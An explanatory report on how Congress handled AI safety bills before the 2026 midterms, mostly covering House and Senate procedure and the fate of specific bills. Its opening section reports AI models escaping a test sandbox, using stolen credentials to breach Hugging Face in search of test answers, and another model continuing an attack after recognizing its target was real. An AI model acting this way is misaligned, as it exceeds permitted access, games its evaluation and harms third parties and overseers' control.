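# Passing AI safety legislation in Congress before an election: the options and why they stall

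## What Congress was asked to do in September 2026, and how a bill becomes law

In September 2026, members of the United States Congress tried to pass a safety law for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They wanted to pass it before the midterm elections of 3 November, when voters chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Over the preceding months, some of those systems had got into other organizations' computers, and researchers at the companies had warned publicly that the technology could kill everyone. No such law passed before the vote. That autumn's politics were part of the reason, but much of the reason is that in any year Congress passes few of the bills its members write, and most of those slowly.

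### The incidents, the warnings and the requests

The demand for action built up over about eight weeks.

- 21 July: OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The models were looking for the answers to the hacking test that OpenAI had set them.
- 28 July: More than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter about the speed of AI development. The headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates it a little. The full text, which the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, so that the option exists if it is ever needed.
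- 30 July: OpenAI's chief rival published Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its staff had gone back over 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to the real systems of outside organizations. Meta later made a similar disclosure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
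- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, by the count in ABC13's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).
- 9 September: Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, agreed with Coxon in public. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted Hubinger's personal estimate: a chance above 10 percent that AI kills all humans within a decade. The same day OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation".
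- 9 to 11 September: Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI.
- 16 September: A letter from 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson signalled that the recess would go ahead, as Stan (2026), in *Action, not vacation*, reported, and by 18 September the House had gone home until after the election, according to McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*.

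OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, but Anthropic's did not, although news reports often said that both had "broken out." OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in the software separating the test environment from the internet and used it to get out. They then combined stolen credentials with further flaws to reach Hugging Face's production database. Anthropic's models already had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. Claude's instructions said it had no access, so it took the real companies it found for part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that this was closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's aims. But the company was assessing itself, and its own account includes a detail that fits poorly with that conclusion. In all four runs of one test, an older model recognized that its target was real and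 carried on anyway. Still, the July events give supporters of a law only one clear case of a model defeating its containment. In the other cases, people had failed to set up containment.

Members of Congress shared a tone of alarm in September but asked for different things. Luna and the 107 Democrats wanted time on the calendar. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, a temporary panel set up for one subject. Senator Josh Hawley prepared an investigation of OpenAI and sent the company 16 questions. Only some members had a specific text they wanted to pass, and Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, judged that lawmakers were still at the stage of "concepts of a plan". One senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong. The companies were also divided. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of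 consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI backed the bipartisan Senate talks then under way, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself.

### What AI safety legislation covers

"AI safety legislation" here means federal law that requires developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, requires them to report serious incidents, or gives somebody the power to stop a model. The term excludes laws on deepfakes, copyright and research funding, which have their own supporters and history in Congress. It also excludes the one AI-related measure that Johnson planned to bring to a vote in September, a bill to keep data centers from raising household electricity costs.

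The three kinds of rule fit what happened over the summer less closely than one might expect. Both companies were already testing their models, and the harm occurred during those tests. A law requiring such tests would have changed nothing unless it also governed how securely companies ran them.

Incident reporting has a similar gap. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but the company did not find them until 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Neither of the two affected organizations it managed to reach had noticed anything. A duty to report applies only once a company knows about an incident, so it would have done little here without a second duty to review the logs.

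The main House proposal on the power to stop a model was the AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require every AI system to keep some means for humans to slow it or shut it down, according to Solender (2026), in *Scoop*. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further and ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The broader FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would create a national framework for how companies develop and release new models.

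Most such bills apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters usually rely on the amount of computation used to train the model or the size of the developer. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for instance, uses a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. When the duties begin matters as much as the threshold. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law that applied only once a company put a model on the market would not have covered it.

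California is also why preemption, a federal provision that overrides state law on the same subject, comes up in nearly every negotiation. In early September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more AI safety bills, which LaCasse summarized in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. One directs a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors. A federal law could override both if it had a broad preemption clause; otherwise, companies would have to comply with it and with the laws of every state that chose to legislate.

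### The path of a bill

Congress has two chambers, the House with 435 members and the Senate with 100, and a bill has to pass both. Any member can introduce a bill with almost no effort, and members often introduce bills they don't expect to pass, to take a public position or please a group of voters.

The bill then goes to the committee that handles its subject, and there most bills stop. The chair of the committee, always a member of the majority party, decides whether to take a bill up at all. If the chair does, the committee may hold hearings with witnesses and then a markup, the meeting at which its members amend the text line by line and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. A bill on frontier models can touch commerce, national security and the courts, in which case several committees may claim a share of it. (Some House members disliked the idea of an AI select committee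 for just this reason: it would cut across the territory of existing panels.)

A bill approved by a committee still needs floor time, meaning debate and a vote in the full chamber. In the House, the majority leadership controls floor time, and bills pass by simple majority. The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but any senator can prolong the debate, and ending it against objection takes 60 votes. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so in practice a contested bill needs support from both parties in the Senate.

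Both chambers must next approve identical text, down to the punctuation. If the Senate changes a House bill in any way, the House must vote again on the changed version, or the two chambers must send negotiators to a conference committee and then both vote on the result. The Senate therefore could not have finished an AI law alone in late September 2026. Whatever it passed would have had to wait for the House, which was not due back until 9 November.

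Finally, the bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but rarely does. If the president does nothing, the bill becomes law after the ten days, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented the bill's return. In that case the bill dies, and Congress cannot override. This exception matters for bills passed in the last days of a Congress.

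Each Congress lasts two years, and the 119th, which is sitting in 2026, runs until 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors must start again by reintroducing it. The weeks between the November election and 3 January are called the lame-duck session because members who are retiring or have lost their seats still vote in it. Congress tends to use those weeks to finish its must-pass bills, which it expects to enact every year, such as the bill that authorizes the armed forces' programs and the bills that fund the government. Members attach other measures to these bills because a bill that is expected to pass can carry provisions that would not get floor time alone.

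### How many bills become law

About 2 percent of the bills introduced in each of the last two completed Congresses became law. According to Congress.gov, the official legislative database, members of the 117th Congress (2021 to 2022) introduced roughly 15,000 bills, of which 362 became public laws. Members of the 118th (2023 to 2024) introduced roughly 16,000, of which 274 became public laws.

AI bills made up a small part of the total. Laurie Harris of the Congressional Research Service counted at least 75 bills in the 117th Congress that dealt with AI or had provisions on it, and six of them became law. None of the six regulated frontier models. The AI Training Act, a typical example, requires the government to teach its purchasing staff about AI. For the 118th Congress, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, listed more than 150 AI bills, none of which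 became law. The two counts use different criteria, so they are weak evidence that the number of AI bills doubled.

The failure of all 150 AI bills also does not, by itself, show that Congress is especially hostile to them. If each bill had the 118th Congress's general chance of passing, about 1.7 percent, two or three would pass on average, and all 150 would fail about one time in thirteen. Total failure is likelier still because members often file near-copies in both chambers, so the bills' chances are not independent. AI bills had also not been around in large numbers for long.

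The 2 percent figure is also a poor forecast for a particular bill, for two reasons. It counts bills by their numbers, so a proposal whose text becomes law inside a larger bill counts as a failure. It also averages over thousands of bills that the leadership never meant to move. The September Senate talks were different because two of the three negotiators controlled steps in the process just described. Ted Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, as majority leader, set the Senate's schedule. The third, Amy Klobuchar, was a Democrat, and the bill would need Democratic votes. LaCasse, relaying a report by the news site Semafor, noted that people close to the talks believed they offered the only realistic chance of a law before the election. Those people had an obvious interest in saying so, but the structure of the Senate gives their claim some support.

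The three negotiators were short of time, and members of Congress tried or proposed several ways to save it. House Democrats pressed the Speaker, who controls the House floor, to change the election-year calendar. Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner turned to unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if nobody objects. Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune tried to settle a text among themselves before any formal stage, but they still had to agree on the regulator's powers and what would happen to state laws. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for a classified briefing, hoping that shared information would change votes. The more drastic options were for the president to recall Congress, as in Luna's special session, or to act alone under emergency powers. The slowest option was to give up on passing a bill before the 3 November election and attach AI provisions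 to a must-pass bill in the lame-duck session afterward, though that bill would also have to get past a White House that opposed regulating AI.

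## The election-year calendar and who controls the House floor

The House of Representatives had one working week in the eight weeks between Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September and the election on 3 November. It had met in the week of 1 September but was away the following week, when the warnings came. It returned on Monday 14 September and left again around Thursday 17 September, until 9 November. That recess lasted about seven and a half weeks, though Democrats called it seven weeks and some reporters called it six. The Senate stayed in Washington longer.

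On 21 July, the House and Senate had only 33 working days in common left in the year (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). At the start of September, House Republican leaders denied rumors that they would cut the month's session short, saying they needed the time for other work, such as the annual defense policy bill (Wu, 2026, *House Republicans may stick around*). By 11 September, only one week remained on the schedule, and McDaniel later described the House as having gone home early.

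The defense bill competed with other business for floor time that week. The government's fiscal year ends on 30 September, and without new funding or a stopgap, many agencies have to close. The House left 13 days before that deadline. Johnson also wanted a vote on the data center bill. AI safety bills were poorly placed to compete because no committee in either chamber had approved a federal AI framework by August (Boudreaux 2026, *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework*). Six lawmakers from both parties had offered a starting point in June, but the leaders of both parties responded coolly and said they wanted something more comprehensive.

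A bill keeps its place in committee through a recess. It lapses when the Congress ends on 3 January, along with any signatures members have collected to force a vote on it. A bill introduced on 14 September therefore had just under 16 weeks before it lapsed, and the House would be away for nearly half of them. Its supporters had to find a way to bring it to the floor in that time, while its opponents could wait for it to lapse.

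### Three routes to a vote

The quickest route is **suspension of the rules**. A single motion sets aside the House's ordinary rules and passes the bill, after 40 minutes of debate and with no floor amendments. Under Rule XV (U.S. House of Representatives, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*), the motion needs two-thirds of the members voting, and the Speaker may accept it only on a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. Using the procedure on other days requires unanimous consent or a separate resolution. The bill doesn't need committee approval first (Congressional Research Service, *Suspension of the Rules in the House*, 2022).

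Passing a bill under suspension of the rules takes two-thirds of the members voting, or 290 if all 435 vote. Democrats won 215 seats in 2024, so even a bill with every Democrat behind it would have needed about 75 Republicans. The House routinely uses this procedure for bills that few members oppose. But the Speaker has to agree first, because no member has a right to make the motion and the Speaker decides whom to recognize for it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).

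Contested bills usually reach the floor under a **special rule**, a resolution that sets the terms of debate for one bill. The Rules Committee writes the resolution, and the House adopts it and then passes the bill, each by simple majority. The majority party gives itself nine of the committee's 13 seats and the Speaker chooses who fills those nine, so the committee rarely acts against the Speaker's wishes.

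House rules build in two short delays here. Members must have had the text of a bill for 72 hours before the House takes it up, and the House cannot normally consider a special rule on the day the committee reports it. The 72-hour rule is weaker than it sounds, because the special rule can itself waive it, and a simple majority is enough to approve the waiver. (A motion to suspend the rules avoids the requirement altogether, since it sets that rule aside with the rest.)

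A thin majority can also lose a vote on a special rule if a few of its own members rebel. Republican leaders were reminded of this risk on 1 September, when two Democrats helped them win a procedural vote. The minority ordinarily opposes special rules, but Democrats might have supplied the missing votes for an AI safety bill that many of them wanted.

When the leadership refuses a vote, members can try a **discharge petition**, which takes a bill away from its committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2023) describes it as generally the only way to get a bill considered without the cooperation of the committee or the leadership, and as difficult by design. It works as follows:

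1. The bill must have been in committee for 30 legislative days before anyone can start a petition.
2. A majority of the whole House, 218 members, must sign. They can do so only while the House is in session, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice* sets out.
3. The petition then waits at least seven more legislative days.
4. A member who signed gives notice on the floor, and the Speaker must set a time for the motion within two legislative days.
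5. The House votes by simple majority on taking the bill from the committee, and then on the bill.

A legislative day runs from when the House convenes after an adjournment until it next adjourns, and usually matches a calendar day on which the House meets. Sessions of a few minutes with no votes also count. The House normally holds one every three days or so during a recess, because the Constitution forbids either chamber to adjourn for longer without the other's consent. Legislative days therefore still accumulate during a recess, but slowly.

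Members can partly avoid the first wait by aiming a petition at a special rule instead of a bill, because the rule needs to spend only seven legislative days in the Rules Committee. The bill it brings up must still have spent 30 days in committee (Exiled Policy, *The Discharge Petition Process Is a Way to Break the Legislative Logjam*), but it can be an old placeholder whose text the special rule replaces. In the current Congress, Democrats used a placeholder called the Breaking the Gridlock Act to force a vote on health insurance tax credits.

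Discharge petitions used to rarely succeed. One did in 2002, and the next success came 13 years later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Forced House Votes Take Off as Rank-and-File Flex Their Power*. Under Johnson's narrow majority, they became a real threat. According to JD Supra's *Discharge Petition*, as of 2026 members had filed 15 petitions since January 2025, and petitions on four subjects had reached 218 signatures. The best known, which forced a vote on releasing government files about the financier Jeffrey Epstein, needed only four Republicans alongside every Democrat.

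The Epstein petition also shows how a Speaker can use the calendar to delay a vote. Representative Thomas Massie filed it on 2 September 2025. It was one signature short that autumn, while Johnson kept the House out of session from 19 September to 12 November during a government shutdown. He did not swear in a newly elected Democrat, Adelita Grijalva, until members returned. She signed the petition that day, and the House voted within a week. Johnson could not stop the vote, but he delayed it for most of two months by controlling when the House met.

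### A bill introduced on Monday 14 September

Suppose a member had introduced a safety bill at noon on 14 September 2026, the day the House came back.

| Route | Votes needed | Earliest House vote | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the rules | Two-thirds of those voting | 14 to 16 September | The Speaker, and many members of both parties |
| Special rule | Simple majority for the rule, then for the bill | 17 September, or the 15th with a waiver | The Speaker, the Rules Committee and a majority of the House |
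| Discharge petition | 218 signatures, then a simple majority | About mid-December | 218 members |

Johnson could have called the bill up under suspension of the rules that afternoon, or on Tuesday or Wednesday. He could also have held the debate on Wednesday and postponed the recorded vote to Thursday. If the bill had won a majority but fallen short of two-thirds, he could have brought it back under a special rule.

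The timetable for a special rule was tighter but workable. The 72 hours would have ended at noon on Thursday 17 September. The Rules Committee could have met on Wednesday and reported its resolution that evening, and the House could have adopted the resolution and passed the bill on Thursday afternoon. If the bill had been introduced on Monday evening, the House would have had to wait until Thursday night to vote or waive the 72-hour requirement. None of this would have left time for a committee hearing or markup.

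A discharge petition could not have worked. The bill needed 30 legislative days before anyone could start collecting signatures, but the House had at most four before it left for recess, and short recess sessions would have brought the total to roughly 18 by Election Day. Even for an older bill that had already served its 30 days, a petition would have needed all 218 signatures before Coxon resigned for the further seven-day wait to end by 17 September.

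So the House could have passed a bill that week, but only with Johnson's help, because the one procedure that didn't need him would have taken months too long.

### The request to stay, and Johnson's answer

House Democrats asked for more time in a letter that Representative Sam Liccardo drafted. The letter was already circulating on 11 September, while the House was still away. It had four named backers that day and 107 signers by the 16th. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* quotes the letter as saying, "We cannot disagree about the imperative for Congress to act."

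The request was milder than some of the coverage suggested. The signers wanted the House to stay until Congress "advances meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards", and a committee vote might count as an advance. They suggested the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act but did not insist on either. They also asked for public debate and "thoughtful amendment", which the quickest route, a suspension vote, ruled out. Such a vote on 15 September would have given members 40 minutes to discuss a technology that some of them believed might kill everyone. Asking for a longer session therefore made more sense than asking for an immediate vote.

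The letter was less impressive as a show of strength. Its 107 signers were about half of the House Democrats and less than a quarter of the House, and a letter has no procedural force. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, and his two deputies pressed the case in public on 17 September, but by then members were leaving. In August, Democrats had made a smaller request, asking Johnson to call the heads of the AI companies to testify, as Stan noted.

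Johnson set out his position in two television interviews on Sunday 13 September. On CNN he argued that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" and that the companies could stop their own work whenever they liked. On NBC he conceded that he would recall members and schedule a vote "if we had a solution" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he told reporters more bluntly that the companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

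Part of Johnson's response addressed a demand that the letter had not made. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause, but neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act would impose one. Johnson's stronger point was that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be. Members of Congress disagreed as well. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on the 15th that no bill had a critical mass of support. The FRONTIER Act, the broadest of the bills, had put off some safety advocates and Democrats because it would override state laws for three years.

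Johnson's condition was hard for anyone else to meet. Members normally arrive at "a solution" through hearings, markups and floor amendments, which require willing committee chairs and a House in session. Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, thought that point had already come: "We have legislative proposals ready." Johnson preferred to start with the companies. He proposed a White House meeting between the president, members of Congress and AI executives, which took place on 29 September, 12 days after the House had left. In remarks his office published as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), he predicted that the meeting would go down as one of the most historic gatherings ever, but the House did not come back early.

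### Whether time was the real obstacle

Arguably, the number of days on the calendar matters little, because leaders set the calendar and can change it. Johnson came close to admitting this on NBC. Congress stayed in session late in the 2008 election year to vote on the bank bailout, and the president can also recall it.

There is good evidence for the objection. The House had time for the data center bill in its last week. In the Senate, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, cited a tight timeline, but he also doubted that any AI proposal was ready for a vote. Republican senators held their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, at the height of the alarm, and several of them told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth. If they had wanted a bill and lacked only time, they would probably have discussed it more. If Johnson had cancelled the recess and still declined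 to schedule a vote under suspension or a special rule, the extra weeks would have produced hearings at most.

But they would also have kept the discharge clock running at full speed, and here the recess did matter. If the House had sat every weekday from 14 September, a new bill would have completed its 30 legislative days on 23 October, and a petition that got all its signatures at once would have finished its further wait on 3 November, Election Day, too late for a vote before the election. But with an old placeholder bill, supporters could have introduced a special rule on 14 September, started a petition on the 23rd and, if 218 members signed immediately, forced a vote in the week of 5 October.

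They would have needed every Democrat and about three Republicans. This was plausible, because Republicans had co-written both of the main House bills and Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session. But it was far from assured, because half of the Democrats had not signed the letter, and co-sponsoring a bill is much easier than defying one's own Speaker a month before an election. Cancelling the recess would also have given any 218 members a way to act without Johnson, and he had no need to give them one. Four days were enough for a bill he supported, so the shortage of time was a real obstacle only for bills he did not support.

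## Quick passage in the Senate: unanimous consent and the 60-vote rule

No senator controls the floor as firmly as the Speaker controls the House. Any senator can ask the Senate to pass a bill immediately, and any other senator can block it by objecting. Between 16 and 30 September 2026, three senators made this request for AI bills, and each time a single Republican objected. The other way to pass a bill takes 60 votes and a week or more of the Senate's time. Only the majority leader, John Thune, could realistically have started that process, and he didn't.

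### How a request works

The Senate does nearly everything by unanimous consent, because it could hardly function under its slow written rules. On 24 March 2026, Thune used it to adjourn until noon the next day and to skip the routine opening business, according to the transcript on GovInfo (2026), the government's publication site. Minor measures often pass this way during the evening "wrap-up", when most senators have gone home. On 13 May, the wrap-up began at 7:09 p.m. and the Senate adjourned 34 minutes later, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2026).

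Party leaders normally check for objections to a bill before anyone asks for unanimous consent on the Senate floor. Their staff send every senator's office a message, known as a hotline, that names the bill and sets a deadline for objecting. Offices that don't reply in time are counted as agreeing. A senator who wants to stop the bill notifies his or her own party's leader, which is called placing a hold.

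A hold works only because the leader expects the senator to object on the floor and sees no point in making a request that will fail. A 2011 Senate order requires senators to publish their holds in the Congressional Record, the official transcript, within two session days. Some do. The Record for 24 March, for example, also contains a notice from Senator Ron Wyden that he intended to object to a measure. But nobody enforces the order, so a senator can delay a bill for some time without the public learning who is responsible.

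If no one places a hold, a senator makes the request on the floor. In 2026 Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to take a House bill on esophageal cancer research out of committee and consider it immediately. The clerk read the title, nobody objected, and the Senate took up the bill, according to the transcript on GovInfo. A bill can pass this way in a minute or two, without a roll call and with very few senators present. If any senator objects, the request fails. The objector doesn't have to give a reason, though most do, and may offer to agree if the sponsor changes the text.

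A senator can also skip the polling and make the request on the floor, where the sponsor finds out whether anyone objects. Senate staff call this a "live UC".

Quick passage usually comes at the end of a slow process. One bill went to the Commerce Committee on 6 October 2025, according to its legislative history on Legilist (2026). The committee approved it two weeks later and formally reported it in February. The Senate passed it with an amendment by unanimous consent on 29 April 2026, nearly seven months after the committee received it. By then, senators' offices had had plenty of time to read it and bargain over changes.

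Senators also use objections to bargain over unrelated bills. On the same day in April, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, sought consent for a bill about a Boys & Girls Club in Paducah (GovInfo has the official text). A colleague offered to drop an objection if Paul would lift his own hold on a measure the colleague called the "Spy Fridge" bill. The colleague said that 99 senators supported that bill and only Paul opposed it, according to the excerpt on congress.wiki (2026).

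### Kennedy's kill switch

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, planned to introduce his AI Emergency Button Act on Wednesday 16 September and asked the Senate to pass it the same evening. The bill would require any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch that can shut the model down. The company, not the government, would control the switch.

Kennedy's worst case was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps using its improved abilities to improve itself further, until people can no longer control it. He presented the kill switch as a limited precaution. "I'm not standing here today suggesting to you I have all the answers," he told the Senate, as quoted in News Facts Network's *Rand Paul Blocks Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill in Senate* (2026).

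He also thought his bill was the only thing Congress could do soon. That morning, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that he considered a larger AI bill "impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. He told them he didn't know whether anyone would object to his bill.

Paul objected, saying Congress should understand the technology before imposing a broad requirement. He worried about how far this one would reach. He said AI was going to be in search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would "have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis", according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed instead a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because he thought another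 study would only cause more delay.

Paul's question about scope was reasonable. Kennedy meant the bill for advanced models, but "advanced" needs a legal definition, and a bad one could easily cover a pharmacy's software. Drafters can prevent this with tools such as the computing threshold in California's law, which senators usually debate in a committee markup. The two senators could also have agreed on a narrower definition and tried again, but only if Paul wanted some version of the bill.

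The switch would have done little about Anthropic's incidents, the earliest of which the company noticed only months later. The bill makes more sense as preparation for the runaway system Kennedy described, but only if the switch still works on a system capable enough to resist it. Engineers would have to show that it does, since a statute can only require them to try.

Kennedy's request did not formally set the bill back, since it could still go through committee. It also got him a day of national coverage for a proposal that had barely existed the day before. But the objection came from a fellow Republican, and Kennedy said there was "no appetite in my caucus to do anything", according to a Fox News story carried by WFMD, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

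If Paul had not objected, the bill would have reached the House with one working day left before its recess. The House's own AI Kill Switch Act was a separate text, so members would have had to pass Kennedy's version. Mike Johnson could have arranged this on Thursday with a special rule, but on Tuesday he had said the companies could police themselves.

### Warner's safety board

Warner's request, on Tuesday 29 September, was for a much bigger law. He was the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act was so new that it didn't yet have a bill number. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives its main terms:

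- An AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set technical standards and security controls for AI developers, and could enforce them.
- Developers of frontier models would give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and would have to put safety plans in place.
- They would report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

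Warner told the Senate the bill was "as pared down as possible". It covered less than the framework he had published in July, which also dealt with competition, workers and the building of AI infrastructure, according to his office's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026). But it was stricter on safety than his earlier bill, the Secure AI Development Act. That bill, introduced on 21 July, would have made incident reporting voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The September bill called for mandatory reporting and a regulator with enforcement powers.

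The security controls best fitted the summer's events, which had happened during testing. The 45-day rule would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype. The reporting deadline might not have changed much, since Anthropic made its incidents public six days after finding them.

Two Democrats joined Warner on the floor. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, argued that companies about to hold "the biggest IPOs in human history" could not be expected to put safety above profit voluntarily. Andy Kim of New Jersey gave the companies credit for some of their recent precautions but thought the bill could be part of a broader way of keeping control. At the White House that day, the president and several technology executives signed a joint commitment that made each company responsible for the safety of its own technology.

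Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that a federal standard had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and that Warner's bill did not. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

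Cruz said he shared the concern about safety and was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk with Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Those talks were also private, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning that the negotiators might fail even to introduce a bill before the election. Senators were therefore choosing between Warner's text and none for the time being. Cruz's complaint about the board's powers was more substantial. A body that can set binding standards for a whole industry needs limits, such as a right of appeal, and senators who had just received the bill had little chance to judge whether it contained good ones.

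Warner had told the Senate that every member he had met, from either party, thought Congress needed to act. That may well have been accurate, but agreeing that Congress should act is much easier than agreeing on who should regulate, and how.

Warner gained a clear public statement of what Cruz, the Commerce chair, wanted in exchange for agreeing, and he lost very little. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he promised on the Thursday to keep pushing the bill, and that two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, had passed the Senate and gone on to the House. Even if Cruz had not objected, the AI safety bill would have had to wait until after the election for the House to act.

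Cruz objected again the next day, this time to a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. She wanted to pass a bill that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, and he alone stopped it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Two of the three failed requests came from Republicans, so it is hard to describe September's objections as one party blocking the other.

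### What it takes to overrule an objection

If a senator objects to a unanimous consent request, the majority leader can still bring the bill to a vote through cloture, the procedure by which 60 senators limit debate. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to schedule such a vote on their own AI bill.

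The bill first has to reach the calendar, the list of measures ready for the floor. It can get there without a committee. Under Senate Rule XIV, the clerk reads a new bill once and then again on a later legislative day, and if a senator objects to going any further, the bill goes onto the calendar instead of to a committee. (The senator who objects is usually a supporter, acting for the leader.)

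The leader then moves to proceed, which means asking the Senate to take up the bill. Opponents can debate that motion without limit, so the leader files a cloture petition with 16 signatures. The Senate must let one full day of session pass before it votes on the petition. If 60 senators agree, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow, and then a simple majority can take up the bill. Opponents can also debate the bill itself without limit, so the leader files a second petition, and the waiting day, the 60-vote requirement and the 30 hours all apply again.

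The 60-vote threshold is three-fifths of all senators in office, regardless of how many vote. A vote of 59 to 0 would fail, so opponents don't need to show up to block a bill. Republicans held 53 seats in 2026, so a bill backed by every Democrat needed 13 Republican votes.

Suppose Thune had wanted to pass an AI bill as soon as the Senate returned from its summer break on Monday 14 September, and a group of opponents had used every available delay. The table gives the earliest date for each step if the Senate sits through the nights and the weekend when it has to, and if it sits only from 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays.

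| Step | Support needed | Nights and weekend | Weekdays only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction and first reading | One senator | Mon 14 Sept | Mon 14 Sept |
| Second reading; the bill goes on the calendar | One objection | Tue 15 | Tue 15 |
| Motion to proceed and first cloture petition | 16 signatures | Wed 16 | Wed 16 |
| Waiting day | None | Thu 17 | Thu 17 |
| First cloture vote | 60 votes | Fri 18 | Fri 18 |
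| Vote to take up the bill, then second petition | Simple majority, 16 signatures | Sat 19 | Wed 23 |
| Waiting day | None | Sun 20 | Thu 24 |
| Second cloture vote | 60 votes | Mon 21 | Fri 25 |
| Final vote | Simple majority | Tue 22 | Wed 30 |

The fast schedule takes nine days and the slower one seventeen. In both, the two 30-hour periods take up to 60 hours of floor time, or six ten-hour days. The Senate often does most of its business between Monday evening and Thursday afternoon, so at its normal pace that would take two weeks or more. It also can't do anything else during those hours without unanimous consent, which the bill's opponents would have strong reason to refuse. On the slower schedule, the final vote falls on 30 September, the day government funding was due to run out.

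A single opponent would have caused less delay. After cloture, each senator may normally speak for no more than an hour, and the Senate can vote if nobody else wants to talk. Against Paul alone, with 60 votes on the other side, Thune could probably have finished on Tuesday 22 September without a weekend session. That is still more than a week of intermittent floor work for a bill that would pass in a minute if Paul did not object. No leader will spend that much floor time on most bills, which is why one senator could hold up the "Spy Fridge" bill against the other 99.

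In practice, even contested measures move faster than the table suggests because opponents give up some of their delays. In July 2026, Senate leaders filed a cloture petition on a resolution on a Monday, won the cloture vote 50 to 45 on Wednesday and scheduled the final vote for Thursday, according to a second history on Legilist (2026). A simple majority was enough because the resolution concerned executive business, such as nominations, not legislation. No opponent objected when the Senate waived a compulsory attendance check and set the time of the final vote by unanimous consent.

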